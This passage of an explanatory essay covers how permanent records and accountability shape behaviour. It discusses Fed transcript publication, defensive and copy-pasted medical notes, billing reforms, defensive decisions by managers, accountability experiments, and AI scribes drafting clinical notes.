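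The evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is stronger than the evidence that they agreed more. The effect on predicted agreement is small and was no longer statistically clear when the researchers used 70 topics. The researchers also found no clear difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of disagreements.

One check also weakens the evidence for discipline. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no clear effects, but the estimate for numbers in the economic discussion was again about 48%. They attribute this to noise because the estimate was very imprecise. The share of time spent on data topics moved in the opposite direction in this test, which supports their explanation.

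### Did the newcomers have more to say?

A member who quotes more figures may have prepared more, or may just want future readers to think so. Hansen and colleagues therefore measured influence, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues later discuss the same policy topics, especially if those colleagues are also influential.

After the change, newcomers' influence on the next meeting's policy discussion rose by between 1% and 5.5% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by between 2% and 12%. The researchers conclude from this that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

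That is reasonable evidence that newcomers' preparation wasn't just for show. But the score measures only whether topics they raised came up again later, so it would presumably also rise if they got better at guessing what Greenspan was about to discuss.

### Scripts and private conversations

The Clinton administration appointed more academic economists to the board in the 1990s, which could have made meetings more technical with or without publicity. These appointments don't explain the main results, which cover only members who were already serving. The results also held when the researchers included everyone else.

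It is harder to tell how much discussion moved out of the recorded meeting. If members settle their differences beforehand, the meeting will contain fewer questions and less disagreement, which is what the transcripts show. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

Regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances than governors to talk privately. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, their main results became stronger, so private talks among governors probably don't explain how newcomers behaved. But this doesn't measure how much debate moved outside the meetings, and presidents could still telephone each other. The committee's official conference calls about monetary policy fell from 16 in the years before the change to five in the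 years after. Members may have been talking elsewhere, or the 1990–91 recession may have given them more to discuss in the earlier period.

The Bank of England's interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because prepared statements benefit from the discipline of publication and contain little spontaneous debate that publication could inhibit. The drawback is that the public sees the reasons members prepared for an audience, but not the debate that may have changed their minds.

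### Did decisions improve?

These studies of the transcripts measure what members said. Hansen and colleagues state that their findings don't show that monetary policy improved after 1993.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate the quality of the advice itself, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. No record shows which recommendations were right, so they built a model in which higher rates are right in a boom and lower rates in a recession. The model describes each member by their leaning towards higher or lower rates, the quality of their information, and their desire to look like an expert. The researchers estimated these traits from the recommendations, then calculated how often members would have been right with and without publicity.

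Publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall, though it did some harm in booms while helping in recessions. Recommendations improved mainly because members restrained their own leanings to look like impartial experts. Those who usually favoured high rates became more willing to recommend low ones, and vice versa. This is the opposite of Prat's example, in which wanting to look competent makes the advice worse.

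The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that some members always know the true state of the economy and that mistakes in booms and recessions are equally serious. Someone who worried mainly about inflation might prefer secrecy, which did better in booms.

Publicity also made regional presidents respond more to unemployment in their own districts. The typical president recommended a rate 0.14 percentage points above the chair's when local conditions were the best in the data, and 0.14 points below it when they were the worst. In the model, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes when the discussions were public, but had no effect when they were secret. The presidents apparently wanted to impress readers in their districts as well as experts on monetary policy, and that made some of their advice worse.

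## Defensive documentation in medical records

Doctors, like the Fed's regional presidents, have to satisfy several audiences at once. The readers of a note about a single visit include colleagues who take over the patient's care, an insurer that decides what to pay, often the patient, and a court if something goes wrong.

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a headache that has lasted two weeks. The doctor examines her, suspects tension, and decides not to order a brain scan unless she gets worse. A colleague who sees her the following week needs to know from the notes why the doctor didn't order a scan and which new symptoms would justify one. The insurer may want proof that the doctor asked enough questions to justify the charge. A lawyer would look for evidence that the doctor considered a tumour or a bleed and warned her about them. The patient may be hurt to read that she "appears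 anxious", although her next doctor might find that useful.

The doctor can try to satisfy everyone by writing more. Two pages of normal findings support the bill and would help in court, but the colleague may miss the two sentences about the scan. This is defensive documentation, which means writing a record to protect the writer from blame in a way that makes it less informative for its readers.

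### Longer notes, mostly repetition

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, measured 2.7 million notes by 6,228 authors at a teaching hospital in Oregon. Between 2009 and 2018, the median note grew from 401 words to 642. They also counted how many of a note's words had appeared in the same order in the author's previous note about that patient. The median share rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. A rough calculation shows how little of the growth was new:

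`new words in 2009 = 401 × (1 − 0.479) ≈ 209`

`new words in 2018 = 642 × (1 − 0.588) ≈ 265`

The typical note gained 241 words, of which only about 56 were new. (This is approximate because it multiplies two medians, and the researchers could measure repetition in only about a million of the notes.)

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. Half of all words were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 54% repeated the same author's earlier writing and 46% repeated someone else's.

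The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but this probably overstates the increase. The collection starts in 2015, so the software couldn't detect text that doctors had copied from older notes. The overall figure of one half is more likely to be too low, because the method misses both these copies and paraphrases.

This repetition makes a record harder to use. Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor with ten typical patients in a day would have to read about 85 single-spaced pages to know their full records. Copying also spreads mistakes. If someone wrongly records that the headache patient is allergic to aspirin and five colleagues copy it, correcting the first note leaves five false ones, and tamper-evident storage would preserve the original error along with the copies.

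Their solution is a shared document that staff update, with old versions kept for legal purposes. A company could do the same with an agent's log by recording each version in a hash chain and showing readers only the latest.

### Billing rules, copying tools and lawsuits

People usually blame long notes on billing rules, copying tools and fear of lawsuits, and the evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

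American insurers pay for visits by level, which until 2021 depended partly on how many items of history and examination the doctor documented. Rule and colleagues found that notes for level-four visits were 28% longer than those for level-three visits, after adjusting for several other factors. The billing rules may explain this difference, but patients with more complicated problems also need longer notes.

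The evidence on tools is more direct because the hospital's software recorded how text entered each note. In 2018, 29% of the average note was typed by hand, 15% was copied, and 56% came from templates, which insert ready-made passages. Notes were about 1.5% longer for each extra percentage point of copied or templated text. Templates may harm accuracy more than copying does, since they can insert normal findings that nobody observed. The headache patient's note might describe her reflexes as normal even if the doctor never tested them.

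Copying also seems to be increasing among doctors in training. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* reports that the share of copied text in their notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the notes became 21% longer.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this copying to the software rather than to laziness. The software requires a new note for each visit and each author, so copying is the easiest way to keep old but important facts in view. When staff don't copy, the facts end up spread across many notes. Notes of telephone calls contain little repetition, but a reader has to go through about a dozen of them to find 500 new words. A ban on copying could therefore make records worse.

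Fear of lawsuits is the hardest cause to establish. In a 2005 survey, 93% of US doctors said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary scans. But that finding concerns treatment, and neither Rule nor Steinkamp measured how worried the people writing the notes were. A better test would compare notes in neighbouring states before and after one of them made it harder to sue doctors.

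### What happened when the billing rules changed

The US government in effect tested the billing explanation when it changed the rules for outpatient visits on January 1, 2021. According to *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, doctors no longer had to collect bullet points about history and examination, and could instead choose the billing level by time spent or by the complexity of their medical decisions.

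Doctors saved little time after the rules changed, which suggests that the old rules were not the main reason for long notes. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes*, which followed 18,392 doctors, found that documentation time per visit eventually fell by 16 seconds in internal medicine, 14 in family medicine, 13 in cardiology and 7 in orthopaedics. It had already been falling slightly before the change. For family doctors, the saving was little more than 1% of the roughly 18 minutes they spent in the record system per visit.

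Time spent writing a note is a poor measure of its padding, though, because a template can insert a page of normal findings in a second. Removing that page saves only that second, even if it makes the note much easier to read. Doctors may also have kept their old templates out of habit or fear of lawsuits.

A small survey of 85 primary care doctors gives more detail. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* asked how much effort they now put into each part of the note:

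| Part of the note | Less effort | No change | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of systems, a checklist of symptoms by part of the body | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| History and physical examination | 41% | 56% | 2% |
| Assessment and plan, where the doctor explains the diagnosis and treatment | 5% | 68% | 27% |

Doctors cut back most on the checklist, which suggests that many had been filling it in for the insurer. But more than a quarter now put more work into the assessment and plan, which the reform hadn't targeted. They may have used the time they saved to explain themselves better. They also had a financial reason to do so, because the complexity of their decisions could now determine their pay.

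Basing a doctor's bill on the reasoning she records is similar to letting a model's chain of thought affect its score. A doctor who writes that she considered a tumour, a bleed and an infection may have weighed all three, or may have learned that such sentences support a higher bill. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* mentions research suggesting that outpatient doctors billed at higher levels after the billing rules changed. The bills alone can't show whether the old rules underpaid difficult thinking or doctors had begun to describe ordinary thinking as difficult.

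### When patients can read the notes

Giving patients access to their notes adds a reader who may object to what the doctor thinks of them. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?* compared cancer specialists' notes before and after patients could read them. Notes on follow-up visits grew by about 500 characters, or five sentences, two of them in the assessment and plan. Notes on first visits didn't change in length, and doctors made slightly fewer corrections and additions to them afterwards.

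The extra sentences could be explanations for patients. They could also be part of the general growth in notes, since the comparison had no group of doctors whose patients lacked access. Measuring length also can't reveal whether doctors left out blunt opinions. Researchers could check this by privately asking doctors what they thought of a patient's case and comparing the answers with the notes.

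### Choosing what is easiest to defend

A record can change a decision as well as how it is described. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) calls a decision defensive if a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another for self-protection. Its example is a manager who hires consultants to recommend what the manager has already decided to do. The consultants' report adds nothing to the decision, but the manager can blame them if things go wrong.

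In a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration, the managers described an average of 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year as defensive. Four in five admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of the ten were defensive. The true figures may well be higher, since people tend to underreport defensive decisions and managers with something to hide could have not forwarded the survey invitation.

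Few managers worried about the law. Of the examples they gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in a job for fear of a confrontation, and parts of the service stalled for 16 months. Managers made fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to mistakes by looking for causes rather than culprits. This is a correlation, and all the measured factors together explained only 13% of the differences between managers. But *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment with 315 managers, supports a causal link. Managers were more likely to decide defensively if they imagined a team where it was unsafe to admit mistakes and a leader who wasn't open and genuine.

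A permanent record makes it easier to identify someone to blame, so its effect probably depends on how people expect the organisation to use it. If a doctor expects to be blamed for any missed tumour, she may order a scan she considers pointless. Her note would then record the scan accurately but give a false reason for it.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes how whole organisations come to work this way. Power argues that auditors can't inspect all the work of a hospital or university, so they check how it checks its own work. The organisation responds by producing paperwork for them to check. At best, staff treat this as a ritual and carry on with the real work, but at worst the paperwork starts to determine how they work. When an audited organisation fails, people often demand more auditing.

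An auditor could check whether every headache note has a signed entry for reflexes. A note filled in from a template would always pass, even if the doctor never tested the reflexes, but a note from a doctor who tested them and forgot to write it down would fail.

Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* raises the same worry about intelligence agencies. If superiors judge analysts on how rigorous their methods look, analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous. But judging people on results also causes problems. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose every year, the managers shifted shipments between years and paid early for services, at a cost to the company.

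### When having to explain yourself helps

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people think better when they have to justify themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research up to that point and concluded that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. Tetlock later said in an interview that most kinds don't improve judgement (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*).

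*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes three main ways people respond to having to explain themselves, and tests them in an experiment. If people know what the audience thinks, they move towards its view, as some Fed officials seem to have done. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments that they were right. They tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning only if they are uncommitted and don't know the audience's views.

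Accountability therefore works best under fairly narrow conditions. A doctor's note meets only some of them:

| Condition | Does it hold for the headache note? |
|---|---|
| She knows before she decides that she will have to explain | Yes, because she writes a note after every visit |
| She hasn't yet committed herself | Yes during the visit, but usually not when she writes the note |
| She doesn't know what the audience wants to hear | Mostly not, because billing rules are public and a lawyer's questions are easy to guess |
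| The audience judges how she decided, and not only the result | Partly, but a court will rarely see the case unless it ended badly |
| She considers the audience well informed and legitimate | Probably true of colleagues, less so of insurers |

The first two rows suggest that it is better to record reasons before acting. If the doctor wrote down her reasons before sending the patient home, she could still change her mind about the scan. Police officers who filled in their forms after a stop could no longer reconsider whether to make it.

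### Tests outside the psychology laboratory

Most of these experiments used students and artificial tasks. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants who had to justify their methods usually didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred. Employees usually do, so they can follow the approved procedure, even a bad one, and describe it in the approved words.

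Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared judging explanations with judging results in a forecasting tournament. For ten months, 1,850 people predicted political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The first group answered only for accuracy.
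- The second answered for how they worked. Other forecasters rated their written reasons, and software measured activity such as how many links they included.
- The third answered equally for both.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, so lower is better. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is:

`(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125`

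The average forecast of the group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the group held accountable for how they worked (lower is better). But people who read explanations from the group held accountable for how they worked improved their own forecasts more. A hospital might accept less accuracy in exchange for more useful explanations when writing a note that the next doctor depends on, but not when making the diagnosis itself.

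Chang and colleagues caution that they tested only one version of each system, and a different way of scoring explanations might have done better.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports experiments in which participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a chief executive suspected of mismanagement and then judged the case from memory. In the first two rounds, the researchers told some participants in the written instructions that someone would assess their judgment. This had no effect, apparently because many missed or ignored it. The third round involved 85 judges and other legal professionals. Those who expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes than the others, but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in writing.

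These samples were small, but the contrast suggests that telling people someone may review a permanent record probably has much less effect than their knowing a colleague will ask about it within days.

### When a model drafts the note

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to the conversation with the patient and draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign. The model's text, with any corrections, then becomes the record others use to judge the doctor.

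In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors who used an AI scribe spent 73 seconds less per patient on documentation during their shift and 9 seconds more after it. Their notes were 690 characters, or about 6%, shorter. The study wasn't randomised, so doctors may have used the scribe for patients who were easier to write about.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, warns that shorter notes could reflect either efficiency or omitted medical details. It also describes a comparison of AI with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The AI's notes were about as good as the human scribes' for adults but worse for children, and doctors added more text of their own when working with the AI. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that doctors were less exhausted with AI scribes, but that the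 tools sometimes invented or left out content.

A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments:

| Quality, out of 5 | Doctor's note | AI-drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Easy to understand | 4.33 | 4.56 |
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |

The AI's notes were more legible and slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since marking three of the 18 notes one point lower would produce it. But the combination is awkward for reviewers, who have less reason to suspect a mistake in a well-organised note.

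The main safeguard is the doctor's review, but these results don't show how well it works. A doctor who saves a minute by typing less looks the same in the data as one who saves it by signing without reading. A hospital could test the review by planting a few harmless errors in drafts, with the doctors' prior consent, and counting how many they correct before signing.

Even if a doctor carefully reviews an AI scribe's draft, the record may not preserve her actual reasons. The scribe works from what she says aloud, and she may have ruled out a bleed without mentioning it. The draft then either omits her reasoning or contains the model's guess at it. If the guess is sensible, she may accept it, and a year later neither she nor a court could easily tell it from what she thought at the time.

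Keeping the audio would let an investigator check the note against the conversation, much as body-camera footage exposed stops that New York police hadn't documented. The doctor would have to say her reasons aloud during the visit for the recording to include them. The patient would then learn why she isn't getting a scan and could object before the doctor made a final decision. The doctor might also start choosing her words with the recording in mind.
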